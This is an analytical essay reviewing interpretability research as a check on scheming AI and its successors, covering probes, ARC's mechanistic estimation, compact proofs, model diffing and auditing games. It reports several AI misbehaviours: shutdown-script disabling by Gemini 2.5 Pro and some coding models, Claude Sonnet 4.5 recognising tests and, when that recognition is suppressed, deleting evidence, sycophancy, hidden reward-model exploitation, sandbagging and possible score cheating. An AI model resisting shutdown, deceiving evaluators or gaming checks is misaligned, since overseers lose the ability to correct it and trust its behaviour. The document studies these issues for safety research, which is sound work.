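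Gao argues that many pragmatic methods will definitely break at some point, and that their users are only hoping they last long enough. That hope may be reasonable for the first transformative systems, which Nanda expects to be much easier to evaluate and control than superintelligent ones. He thinks a method that helps only with these first systems is still worth having. But later successors would need other methods.

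Partial tools may also fail even when they work as designed. Segerie quotes Hubinger's warning that a deceptive model may not be planning its deception when it is tested. A cleaning robot in a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle, and a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for seizing it. It might cooperate because pleasing an overseer is a good general strategy when there is one. If so, a search for suspicious thoughts would find nothing. A much fuller account of how the network chooses its actions might still predict what it would do without an overseer. This is one of the best reasons to want more than partial tools, although it doesn't show that the fuller account is attainable.

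### Is evidence from inside a model more reliable?

Nanda shares Amodei's distrust of behavioural tests, but he complains that people hold these tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. Interpretability also misses features, and an intelligent system might learn to arrange its computations so that researchers cannot read them with the available tools.

Hendrycks and Hiscott describe two results showing that evidence from inside a model can be as misleading as an answer it gives. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision, and the highlights often look right to a person. But a 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values, so the maps could not have been showing what the model had learned. In 2021, researchers studying BERT, an early language model, collected the sentences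 that most strongly activated a particular neuron and found a convincing pattern. On a different set of texts, the neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentences.

Google DeepMind's team no longer thinks that working with a model's internals is inherently more rigorous than other methods. It now thinks rigour comes from forming careful hypotheses, trying to prove them wrong, and drawing evidence from several sources. On this view, interpretability is still valuable because even a mediocre signal helps if it fails in different cases from the other signals.

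Suppose behavioural tests catch 80 percent of scheming systems and a white-box check catches 50 percent. If the two fail independently, only 10 percent of schemers escape both, half as many as escape the behavioural tests alone. If the white-box check catches only schemers that the tests already catch, it adds nothing. Reaching Nanda's 99.9 percent would take eight such white-box checks, all failing independently of one another and of the behavioural tests. Such independence looks very unlikely, since the checks would share techniques and a capable schemer would be trying to get past all of them.

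Among white-box tools, Nanda recommends probes most warmly. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect something specific, such as a request for dangerous help. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he calls himself "a big convert to probes", which he finds boring but effective. Probes take little enough compute to run all the time, so a developer can use them as a first filter and run a slower check, such as having another AI system read the model's written reasoning, when a probe flags something.

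Nanda's argument defeats the claim that interpretability can supply a guarantee that behavioural evidence cannot. It doesn't defeat the weaker premise that behavioural evidence alone is not enough, and the case for late understanding needs only that premise. He also compares the two kinds of evidence mostly as they are now, and they may develop differently. Behavioural tests become less informative as models get better at recognising them. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that ambitious work could eventually achieve much more, because researchers who understand a fault can correct its cause, and because a model may find it harder to hide from a deeper account of how it works. But nobody has yet developed the methods this would require.

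### Do other methods do each job better?

Segerie made the most sweeping version of this argument in 2023, and acknowledged that he had deliberately overstated his claims so that people would dispute them. He argued that whatever someone wants to achieve with interpretability, they could probably achieve better without it. Some researchers hoped, for instance, that studying induction heads would help predict sudden gains in ability during training. Segerie replied that behavioural measurements had already revealed the sudden gain in copying, and that interpretability added only that the heads appeared at the same time as the gain. He thought that if a laboratory ever announced that it had discovered deception in a language model, it would probably have found it by prompting.

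He was even more critical of a proposal called enumerative safety, in which researchers would list every feature in a model and check the list for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a system that would use guns or to one that warns people about them. He argued that danger comes from how features combine and what a system does with them, much as the danger of a substance is hard to predict from its individual atoms.

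Later cases have supported him more often than not. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. Potts recounts that people noticed the problem in its behaviour, traced the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as is publicly known, no study of the model's internals played a part. Potts defends interpretability, but admits he still has no safety success story to point to.

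Google DeepMind's team reports a similar experience. It investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. Applying complicated white-box methods to such a large model would have taken substantial resources, so the researchers began by reading the model's written reasoning. The model seemed confused about which of two instructions took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, it always complied. Other researchers later found that some OpenAI coding models still resisted occasionally despite the clarification, so the explanation does not cover every model.

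Segerie's claim is too strong in its general form, though. After Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned to recognise alignment tests, researchers made the tests partly effective again by altering the model's activations. The Google DeepMind team cannot think of a method it would expect to work better. However, the alteration was simple, and the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model. This result is a success for partial tools and gives little support to reverse-engineering.

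Hendrycks and Hiscott argue from the field's record, concluding that the returns so far have been "roughly nonexistent". One of their examples is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. Researchers spent months finding a group of components that seemed to carry out one task, but the components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. In another example, sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying networks from the top down, as meteorologists study weather without following every molecule. Hendrycks helped develop one such method, representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them, for example to make a model more honest.

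This method uses a model's internals, so it is another partial tool of pragmatic interpretability rather than an alternative to white-box evidence. The verdict on interpretability's record also seems too harsh. The Google DeepMind team describes a project that used sparse autoencoders to find features that show whether a model recognises the person or thing it is asked about. Adjusting these features could make the model invent facts or refuse to answer simple questions. Potts adds that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another kind of language model. Gains like that may not reassure Segerie, who warned that interpretability could speed up AI capabilities.

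This record is also limited evidence about work that pays off late. Most of the comparisons concern current models, which often write out their reasoning, and jobs that simple methods can already do. The case for late understanding is about systems for which those methods have stopped working. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on assessing the risk from a model, he would rely in the near term on large, diverse teams of people and AI systems trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to fail eventually as the stakes rise and the situations become more adversarial.

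The sceptics disagree about how much of that investment should go to ambitious research. Hendrycks and Hiscott would reduce the field's resources and plan as if mechanistic interpretability will not work out, but they do not ask researchers to stop exploring it. Google DeepMind's team calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and says it is not asking for that work to end. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an earlier dialogue, one participant urged researchers to do immediately useful work, but also to test the field's core ambitious hopes before scaling up mediocre results to larger models.

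Nanda thinks interpretability is worth funding as one layer among several defences, and his pessimistic forecast covers only what human scientists will achieve. He considers it reasonably likely that AI systems will do the equivalent of thousands of years of interpretability research before superintelligence. They might, for example, inspect every feature in an autoencoder in detail. He does not feel able to predict what would happen in that case. Even if AI systems can do this research, he suspects developers should first use them to help oversee and control other AI systems.

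## The case for explanations that machines find and check

Hendrycks and Hiscott object that no explanation short enough to hold in mind can capture terabytes of weights. This objection matters only if a person has to understand the explanation. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts that an explanation may be as big as the network and no easier to read. It asks only that an algorithm can use the explanation to predict what the network will do. People would use the algorithm to estimate, for example, how often a system would disable its monitors, and would judge it by how accurate its predictions were.

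### ARC's plan and its two bets

Paul Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), written when he returned as ARC's executive director, sets out the plan. He sees a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI systems are broadly superhuman, and he wants a backup. He worries that ordinary training can only reward behaviour, which a scheming model can fake.

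ARC hopes to get around this in three steps:

1. Find a mechanistic explanation of why the network does well on its training data.
2. Use the explanation to predict what the network will do in situations that training did not cover.
3. Build those predictions into the training objective, so that training penalises a model for what it would do elsewhere.

Suppose a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. On the training data, it looks just like an honest model. But a good explanation of its accuracy would have to include the role of this belief, so the predicted accuracy would drop when the model no longer holds the belief.

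The plan depends on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has an explanation. If simulated billiard balls keep drifting to one side of the table, or a search algorithm that should succeed 1 percent of the time succeeds 99 percent of the time, people have nearly always found out why. Neural networks are the main exception so far. For example, Christiano says nobody can predict how often GPT-5.6 will solve problems from a simple family without running it. He thinks networks differ from other computations only in complexity, and that this bet is very likely right.

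An explanation in this sense can be much weaker than a proof. Mathematicians have never proved that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, but a simple argument that treats primes as if they were scattered at random predicts that there are. ARC would count that argument as an explanation, which makes the bet more plausible.

The riskier assumption is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians both find and explain patterns by hand. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, finds far more complicated patterns, so Christiano hopes it can find their explanations too. *Competing with sampling* states a version of this conjecture in which finding the explanation takes about as much computation as training the network. Christiano thinks the conjecture is less than 50% likely to be true.

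He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to do so for models trained on real-world data, and to answer questions that sampling cannot. Counting smaller benefits too, he thinks ARC's next few years of work might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 percent to 19.6 percent. The post is partly a recruitment appeal, so he has an incentive to be optimistic. He also thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months, which is unusually quick for such an ambitious programme. He wants the work done now because he expects efforts to delay dangerous systems to gain months or years, not decades.

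### Explanations as proofs

The plan needs explanations that a computer can check, and the strictest kind is a mathematical proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), from a project that ARC funded, used reverse-engineering to prove how accurate particular networks are. The researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average the networks were right on 99.92 percent of inputs. They found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to.

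A proof that doesn't use this finding has to run the network on every possible input. With 64 numbers and four positions, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences. A computer can run them all, but each extra position multiplies the count by 64, and ten positions would give more than a quintillion.

Understanding the network reduces the number of sequences the proof has to check. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies, so its output on a varied sequence is a blend of its outputs on simpler ones. Take the sequence 12, 50, 7, 31. The simpler sequences also end in 31 and have 50 as their largest number, but they contain at most one other number from the original, which may be repeated. If the network outputs 50 on all of them, it must output 50 on the original too. The order of the first three numbers hardly affects this network, so the proof assumes the worst order. Each case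 is then defined by the largest number, the last number, a third number, and how many copies of the third number there are. This gives 178,816 cases, about 94 times fewer than before.

This proof guaranteed less than the full check did. It treats a sequence as a failure if any of its simpler relatives fails, even when the network gets that sequence right. Proofs that relied more heavily on the interpretation were shorter still, and guaranteed even less:

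| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | about 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat a number's size as all that attention depends on, roughly | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up two of the leftover effects | about 2 million | 34.9% |
| A short proof with crude bounds on several leftovers | about 2 million | 0.0003% |

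Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and tested the method on a further 604 models. Shorter proofs needed more understanding and gave looser guarantees. Among proofs of about the same length, the guarantee tended to be tighter when the simplified description matched the network more closely. The guarantee can therefore be used to grade the explanation, and unlike a patching experiment, it cannot make a false explanation look correct. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later papers on the method and recommends it for testing any mechanistic explanation, however researchers found that explanation.

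Gross and colleagues also identified the main obstacle to proofs about larger networks, which they call compounding structureless noise. Every simplification of a network leaves small errors with no describable pattern, and a proof must assume they combine in the worst possible way. If 100 parts each add an error of 0.01 in an unrelated direction, the total will typically be about 0.1, but the proof has to allow for 1. When Gross and colleagues simplified several tables of weights separately, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed practically nothing. They suspected that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't combine in the worst way. They suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, an idea ARC has since pursued.

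### Predicting a network's behaviour without running it

A mechanistic estimate is a prediction of a network's behaviour that researchers deduce from its structure rather than by running it on many inputs. If a model behaves well on each of 100 test inputs, sampling suggests that it nearly always behaves well. In a mechanistic estimate, those results count only for those 100 inputs, and researchers must justify any conclusion about other inputs from the weights. This rule suits the study of scheming, where the tested inputs may be unrepresentative because the model can recognise them as tests.

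In January 2026, ARC released a collection of tiny trained networks, described in the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, and one of them makes a good worked example. It has ten weights and two internal neurons, A and B. It reads two numbers, x and then y, and must give the position of the second largest, which with two numbers means the smaller. It is wrong about once in 13,000 random pairs. The researchers also built an idealised version by hand, which works as follows:

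1. After it reads x, A holds x if x is positive, B holds −x if x is negative, and the other neuron is zero.
2. After it reads y, A holds y − x if that is positive, and B holds x − y if that is positive. The other neuron is again zero.
3. The score for the first position is A − B, and the score for the second is B − A. The network picks the higher score.

When the inputs are 3 and then 5, A is 3 and then 2, while B stays at zero. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network picks the first position, which holds the smaller number. This version always gives the right answer.

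The trained network's weights are slightly off. The second position's score minus the first's is ax − by, where a and b are positive and depend on which of six sectors of the plane contains (x, y). Ideally, a and b would be equal. In four sectors they differ, but only in a way that pushes the network towards the right answer. The other two sectors contain the line x = y, and there a and b agree to about one part in 2,048. The network therefore makes mistakes only in a thin wedge between the lines x = y and ax = by.

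In each of these two sectors, the wedge is about 1/4,096 of a radian wide, so together the wedges take up about 1/2,048 of a radian. The test pairs come from a distribution with no preferred direction, so the error rate is that angle divided by a full circle:

1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 / 12,900.

This is very close to the measured rate and took only a few calculations. Matching it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

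ARC also measures whether an explanation is complete by counting the coincidences it leaves unexplained. A check that was as likely to fail as to pass counts as one bit of surprise. The explanation above needs 18 such checks and two near-equalities worth about 11 bits each, for a total of about 40 bits. An explanation is complete if its total is no more than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the network, and ARC thinks this one plausibly qualifies. In principle, the count gives a definite answer to Nanda's complaint that nobody can say how much of a network researchers would have to understand, though so far only for networks this small.

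Explanations have the largest advantage over sampling when events are rare. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three conditions at once, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If researchers know from the system's internals that the conditions are independent, they can estimate each probability with about a million runs and multiply the results. This gives them a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ from about 3 million runs, while sampling alone would need about 10¹⁸. However, the estimate relies entirely on independence. If a learned mechanism made the three conditions always occur together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. A model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to cause harm would have exactly this kind of mechanism, so the estimate is only as reliable as the search for such mechanisms.

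### How far the method reaches

ARC has succeeded only with very small trained networks. The AlgZoo networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights, and the largest that ARC more or less fully understands has 32. That network reads three numbers and is right 98.5 percent of the time. Checking it sector by sector would be too laborious, because the number of sectors grows exponentially as a network makes more successive calculations. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

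ARC's researchers have put substantial effort into a network with 432 weights and 16 internal neurons, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. They found that several of the neurons track the largest number so far, or the largest when one number is left out. Interpretability researchers often publish findings of this kind, and this one was good enough for ARC's researchers to build a better network by hand, with 99 percent accuracy. But most of the 11 neurons they had not explained are more densely connected, and the errors in their approximations grew as they moved on to more complicated neurons. They could not turn what they knew into a good estimate of the original network's accuracy. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough just to match the efficiency of sampling on this network.

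In August 2026, Christiano said that explaining the AlgZoo models would still be a huge milestone, and that he did not think any interpretability method could do it. One reader replied with an AI-written summary of a tool that supposedly derives the accuracy of the 432-weight network from its weights. The derived figure matched a sampled one to all six decimal places given. Sampling normally needs tens of billions of runs to be that precise, so the two figures may come from the same sampled inputs. In that case, the tool would have sorted the network's errors without predicting them. Outsiders cannot check this while the tool's code is private.

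ARC has made more progress on untrained networks, whose weights are random. It plans to estimate the behaviour of these networks first, then adapt the methods to each step of training. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates a network's average output by summarising the activations at each layer. The summary includes each neuron's average, how pairs of neurons vary together, and measures of how far the activations depart from a bell curve. The method calculates each layer's summary from the previous layer's summary and the weights between them, and the last summary gives the network's average output.

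For networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions of this method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method also estimated how often an output would cross a high threshold. With about as much computing as 5,695 runs of the network, its typical error stayed below 30 percent for events 100 times rarer than one in 5,695, a rarity at which sampling is worse than guessing zero.

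This is an achievement on the kind of question that matters for safety, but a random network has no hidden aims to find. Wu and colleagues also tried the third step of ARC's plan by training a small network directly on their estimates to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees hold only for random weights. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) reports that, on language models with one to four layers, clever methods that used only inputs and outputs did better than methods that used the weights, and both did better than plain sampling.

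ARC has also opened a contest for outsiders to improve on its methods. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that these methods break down as networks get deeper, and asks contestants to estimate the outputs of random networks, with AI assistance allowed. A clear numerical score makes it easier for AI systems to search for better methods, though ARC warned that contestants could cheat its tool for counting computation, and an AI system searching for a high score might do the same. In June 2026, the contest moved from networks with 8 layers to networks with 32, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, by contestant skye_nygaard (2026), reports an error about 2.7 times lower than a sampling baseline on the 50 public networks, or 4.2 times lower on the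 contest's adjusted score. The entry runs a fixed set of carefully chosen inputs through every network, so it is closer to better sampling than to explanation. ARC had strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling altogether. This one self-reported result is evidence against that expectation for deep networks, though not proof.

This approach still lacks a way to find the structure that training creates. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's overview of the Alignment Research Center's work, ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind, and continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

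### What a decision-maker would get

If ARC succeeded, the people deciding whether to deploy a successor system would get a probability, even for events too rare for any test to trigger. They would have to supply a precise question, but they would not need to follow the explanation behind the probability or judge an AI system's plain-language account of another system.

When a reader asked what ARC's explanation of a chess program would look like, Christiano replied that it would never include a statement that the program was not trying to win. But if someone asked for the program's chance of winning from a given position, the answer would be lower in positions where the program was not trying, because trying contributes to winning. For a system that might seize power, he would ask how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. He expects that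 probability to jump when the system begins a takeover attempt.

This would fail if the system took over in a way that investigators would not notice. Christiano suggests asking instead what they would find if they shut down all AI systems and investigated at the most damning moment, but he calls even that "far from bulletproof". Gross and colleagues could prove something about their networks because the largest of four numbers is easy to define, but nobody has a definition that clear for a system that does not deceive its overseers. *Competing with sampling* suggests using a group of AI models as a catastrophe detector, while noting that a system smarter than the detector could fool it. In that case, even an accurate estimate of how often the detector raises an alarm could be very different from how often something terrible happens.

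One reader of Christiano's post argues that the problem is deeper than a missing definition, because whether an action serves someone's intentions depends on what they wanted, what they were mistaken about and whom else the action affects, and none of this is in the weights. The reader accepts that mechanistic explanations could give strong assurance about narrower matters, such as whether a system accesses data it shouldn't or takes an irreversible step without asking. ARC has not solved the wider problem. Its overview calls the question of what to align a system to the most neglected part of the agenda, and Christiano says his ideas for pointing to properties nobody can define are far from complete. A guarantee about a list of forbidden acts would still be a valuable part of a safety assessment, but a schemer could do harm in ways not on the list.

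The estimate also depends on which inputs the system will face. Real inputs do not follow a simple formula, so ARC would learn about them by sampling. The overview argues that this is safe because nothing has shaped the natural world to fool people, as training may have shaped a model. That argument is weaker after transformative AI arrives, when many of a system's inputs will come from other AI systems, some of which may have aims of their own.

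ARC would also use its estimates to train models. Amodei advised against training on interpretability signals because they would then no longer be an independent check, and a reader asked Christiano why a model would not learn to fool the explanation instead of the test. Christiano replied that tests cannot distinguish two models that behave identically in training, while a mechanistic estimate can penalise the one that would misbehave elsewhere. ARC would still have to analyse each method on the assumption that the model is trying to defeat it. That standard is reasonable, but ARC does not yet have a method for trained networks to apply it to.

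A proof would also give more assurance than an estimate to anyone who distrusts the developer. An outsider with the weights can recheck a proof, however large it is. ARC's estimator would not check whether the explanation it receives is true. ARC argues that this check is unnecessary because the method that produces explanations would be reliable on average across training runs. ARC also expects to have to watch a network during training, since in the worst case nobody could recover its structure from the finished weights. A regulator or rival government that received only the weights, the explanation and the resulting probability would therefore have to trust the developer's record of how it trained the system.

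## Does understanding of one AI system carry over to its successors?

If ARC's algorithm worked, it would produce a new explanation for every network without needing information about earlier ones. People cannot start over so easily, so what they learn about one network is useful after transformative AI arrives only if it helps them judge the network that replaces it.

### How one audit could build on the last

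Suppose a laboratory understands Agent N fairly well and has just finished training Agent N+1. Its auditors could reuse their earlier work in four steps:

1. **Match shared features.** They run both models on the same texts and look for directions in Agent N+1 that behave like the ones they already know, such as the direction behind refusals.
2. **Rerun known tests.** If removing the refusal direction made Agent N comply with harmful requests, removing its counterpart should have the same effect on Agent N+1.
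3. **Isolate what is new.** They list features that have no counterpart in Agent N, or that have become much more active, and study those first.
4. **Report what stays unexplained.** They state how much of Agent N+1's activity their features fail to rebuild, and which behaviours they could not trace to a cause.

Researchers would save effort by concentrating on what is new in a successor. The danger is in what remains unexplained, because a mechanism that existing tools cannot detect would be there.

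Auditors could inherit facts, methods or standards of proof from work on earlier models. A fact describes one model, such as which direction controls its refusals. A method is a way to find such facts, such as training a sparse autoencoder. A standard of proof is a test that a claim must pass before people rely on it, such as showing that pushing the model along a random direction doesn't have the same effect as pushing it along the claimed one. A method could keep working for years after a fact it produced suddenly becomes useless.

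### Facts about one model

The best evidence on facts comes from Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. They tested tools built inside one model in another, covering all 110 ordered pairs of 11 open models from five families with 1 to 72 billion weights. One tool was the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Adding it to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests.

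They ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a linear map that predicts the second model's activations from the first's. They then passed the direction through the map, added the result to the second model, and compared the refusals it caused with those caused by the second model's own direction. With a map fitted on ordinary questions, the carried direction had 54 percent of the effect of the second model's own. Adding harmful and harmless instructions to the map's data raised this to 102 percent, and 16 of each kind were enough. Random directions had at most 1 percent. Model size hardly mattered, since a direction from a Llama model with 1 billion weights had 101 percent of the effect of the native direction in one with 70 billion. This is encouraging for carrying knowledge from weaker systems to stronger ones.

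They also worked out when a carried tool should succeed. Assume that, on the relevant prompts, the second model's activations are a linear function of the first's, plus noise. Let c measure how much of the tool's direction the map's data cover, from 0 if the data never vary along it to 1 if they cover it fully. Averaging over the noise, the angle θ between the carried direction and the native one satisfies

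sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − c²),

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. For refusal, c was 0.88 with ordinary questions alone and 0.995 with the extra instructions. In the best case, where κ is 1, the bound allows an angle of about 28 degrees with ordinary questions and about 6 degrees with the extra instructions. An auditor can calculate c without any labels from the new model, and so get some warning of a bad transfer. Refusal runs with c of at least 0.95 recovered 99 percent of the native effect on average, and runs with c below 0.8 recovered 4 percent.

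The map's data must match the tool's input quite closely. Another of the tools, built to pick the right answer to multiple-choice science questions, recovered only 16 percent of the native gain with the ordinary map, even though the map's data included 600 questions from the same source. The tool's input is a question followed by a possible answer, but those 600 questions came without answers. Adding candidate answers to the data raised the figure to 88 percent.

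This seriously limits safety audits. To carry over a detector for hidden aims from one model to another, auditors would need prompts that trigger the relevant processing in both, and they lack such prompts for a model that conceals its aims.

Transfer can also save little work. Armstrong and colleagues could build a refusal direction in the second model directly from the same 32 prompts, and it had 97 percent of the effect, compared with 103 percent for the transferred one. The transfer showed that the two models have corresponding mechanisms, but it saved no work. The transferred tool for science questions was about as useful as 25 labelled questions. When a method is this easy to rerun, it matters little whether its old results carry over. Transfer would matter far more for findings that took months, such as a detailed circuit, but Armstrong and colleagues did not test circuits or sparse-autoencoder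 features.

Cruder transfers do worse. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes moved between a Llama and a Qwen model performed 32.5 to 47.6 percent worse than probes trained on the receiving model. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), ordinary probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did no better than chance, even though the two models have the same number of layers and the same activation size. Probes that described each activation by its relation to a shared set of reference examples transferred well. Armstrong and colleagues also cite a study by Syed that comes closer to what an auditor wants. Syed mapped a direction linked to misalignment across four model families. The mapped direction changed behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much.

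Findings about reasoning circuits may be the least likely to carry over to later models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models layer by layer with an index that is 1 when two sets of activations have the same shape. The index was 0.875 before the layers in which the models settle on an answer and 0.274 after them. The paper concludes that findings about how models process their input, including induction heads, should generalise, while findings about reasoning in late layers probably will not. Switching off a single attention head changed up to 43 to 63 percent of answers in models with the older attention design, but at most 20 percent in models with a newer design in which heads share some of their calculations. Most published circuits come from models with the older design.

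These predictions are based on similarity scores, and the work did not include transferring a circuit from one model to another. All the evidence on both sides also concerns models from roughly the same period. Agent N+1 may differ from Agent N in ways that Llama and Qwen do not differ from each other.

### Comparing two models to find what changed

Model diffing compares two models' internals to find how they differ. Programmers do something similar when they review only the lines of code that have changed since the last version. Model diffing could give auditors a list of new features, and it doesn't require them to guess in advance what the new model might do wrong.

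A crosscoder is one tool for this. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once:

1. Researchers run both models on the same text and pair up the activations at matching words.
2. The crosscoder converts each pair into a single list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero.
3. It rebuilds both models' activations from that one list, so every feature has a direction dᴬ in model A and a direction dᴮ in model B.
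4. Researchers compare the lengths of the two directions with the ratio ‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖). A ratio near 0.5 means that the models share the feature, and a ratio near 1 means that only A has it.

Crosscoder training favours features that help to rebuild both models, so the method is biased against finding the differences it is meant to find. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) describes a modified design that reserves some features for each model alone. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, this design found more of the exclusive concepts than earlier designs did, though usually with more false alarms. Every design learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones, so an auditor who stops training the crosscoder too early would be more likely to miss exclusive concepts than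 shared ones.

Jiralerspong and Bricken were also the first to use crosscoders on models with different architectures. Comparing Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, they found features in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a feature in Llama for American exceptionalism. Strengthening or weakening a Party-alignment feature switched censorship on and off. The standard crosscoder found only one broad Party-alignment feature and missed the American exceptionalism feature. To check that the shared features really corresponded, they took a direction that made Llama sycophantic and rebuilt it from shared features. Adding the rebuilt direction to Qwen made it sycophantic in much the same way.

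These results show that diffing can work between quite different networks of modest size, but not that it would catch a dangerous successor. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that it could have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before release, but this is hypothetical. Diffing also finds new features more readily than new combinations of old ones. If Segerie is right that danger comes from how ordinary features combine, Agent N+1 could scheme using concepts that Agent N already had, and the list of features found only in Agent N+1 would look harmless.

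### What Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it stopped recognising tests

The best-known use of diffing on a commercial model appears in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the document that reports how the company tested the model. Before the 2025 release, Anthropic's researchers compared an early snapshot, taken during the later stages of training, with the final version. They ran alignment tests on both and ranked sparse-autoencoder features by how much more active they had become. Several of the features that increased most represented fake, suspicious or fictional content. Little had changed on ordinary documents.

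This suggested that Sonnet 4.5 may have scored well because it recognized that it was being tested. In one test of 100 staged scenarios, each with an opportunity to do something unethical, the model never took a misaligned action, but in more than 80 percent of the scenarios it wrote that it seemed to be in a test.

To check whether recognising the test affected the model's behaviour, the researchers collected 14 directions that might represent this recognition. Ten were features, and they calculated the other four by subtracting activations on contrasting prompts, such as one stating that the assistant was being tested and one stating that it was having a conversation. Pushing the model's activations away from each direction in turn always made it mention tests less often. Some of these changes also made it misbehave in up to 8 or 9 percent of scenarios, though the rate for most directions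 was between 0 and 5 percent. Pushes of the same size along ten random feature directions never produced a misaligned action.

In one scenario, the model learned that it had been leaking a company's techniques and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window. The unaltered model refused to delete it. With the testing direction suppressed, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files without comment.

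The rise from 0 to 8 or 9 percent shows that the perfect score overstated how well the model would behave when it did not suspect a test. It doesn't show that the model was scheming, because recognising a test might remind a model of its principles, as Anthropic points out. The figure is also the highest from 14 attempts, and suppressing a direction may do more than remove suspicion. Anthropic suggests that the altered model may have fallen into a mode of taking whatever actions the scenario offered. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved about 11 percent of the time on the same scenarios with no alteration, so even the worst altered version was no worse than its predecessor. Some features for harmful AI personas also became less active during training, which suggests that part of the improvement was real. In the early snapshot, without any intervention, the suspicion features predicted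 misbehaviour only weakly.

This audit built on earlier models. The researchers worked out where to look by comparing the model with an earlier snapshot, and judged how bad the result was by comparing it with Sonnet 4. Neither comparison required identifying a circuit. But a clean record on staged scenarios, which Anthropic might once have accepted as proof, was no longer adequate because the successor could recognise them.

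### Auditing games, and what looking inside added

Unlike the Sonnet 4.5 researchers, the players of an auditing game don't know what they are looking for. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one such game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The biases ranged from favoring chocolate in recipes to penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them while hiding that it was doing so. Its underlying aim was to get high scores from the reward model. The four teams were not told this aim, and three worked it out.

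Later work with the same model makes this look less reassuring for audits of successors. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents, the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents. They failed with one trained on data that left the documents out. A sparse autoencoder has no features for concepts its training never covered, so one made for Agent N would lack features for anything new that Agent N+1 had learned.

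A harder game involved models that deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a single team of auditors examined ten models and could not identify the underperformers from outputs alone. White-box methods, including sparse autoencoders and probes, looked promising afterwards, but the researchers tried them only once they knew which models were underperforming. The researchers caution that this is not strong evidence that the methods would have identified these models during the game.

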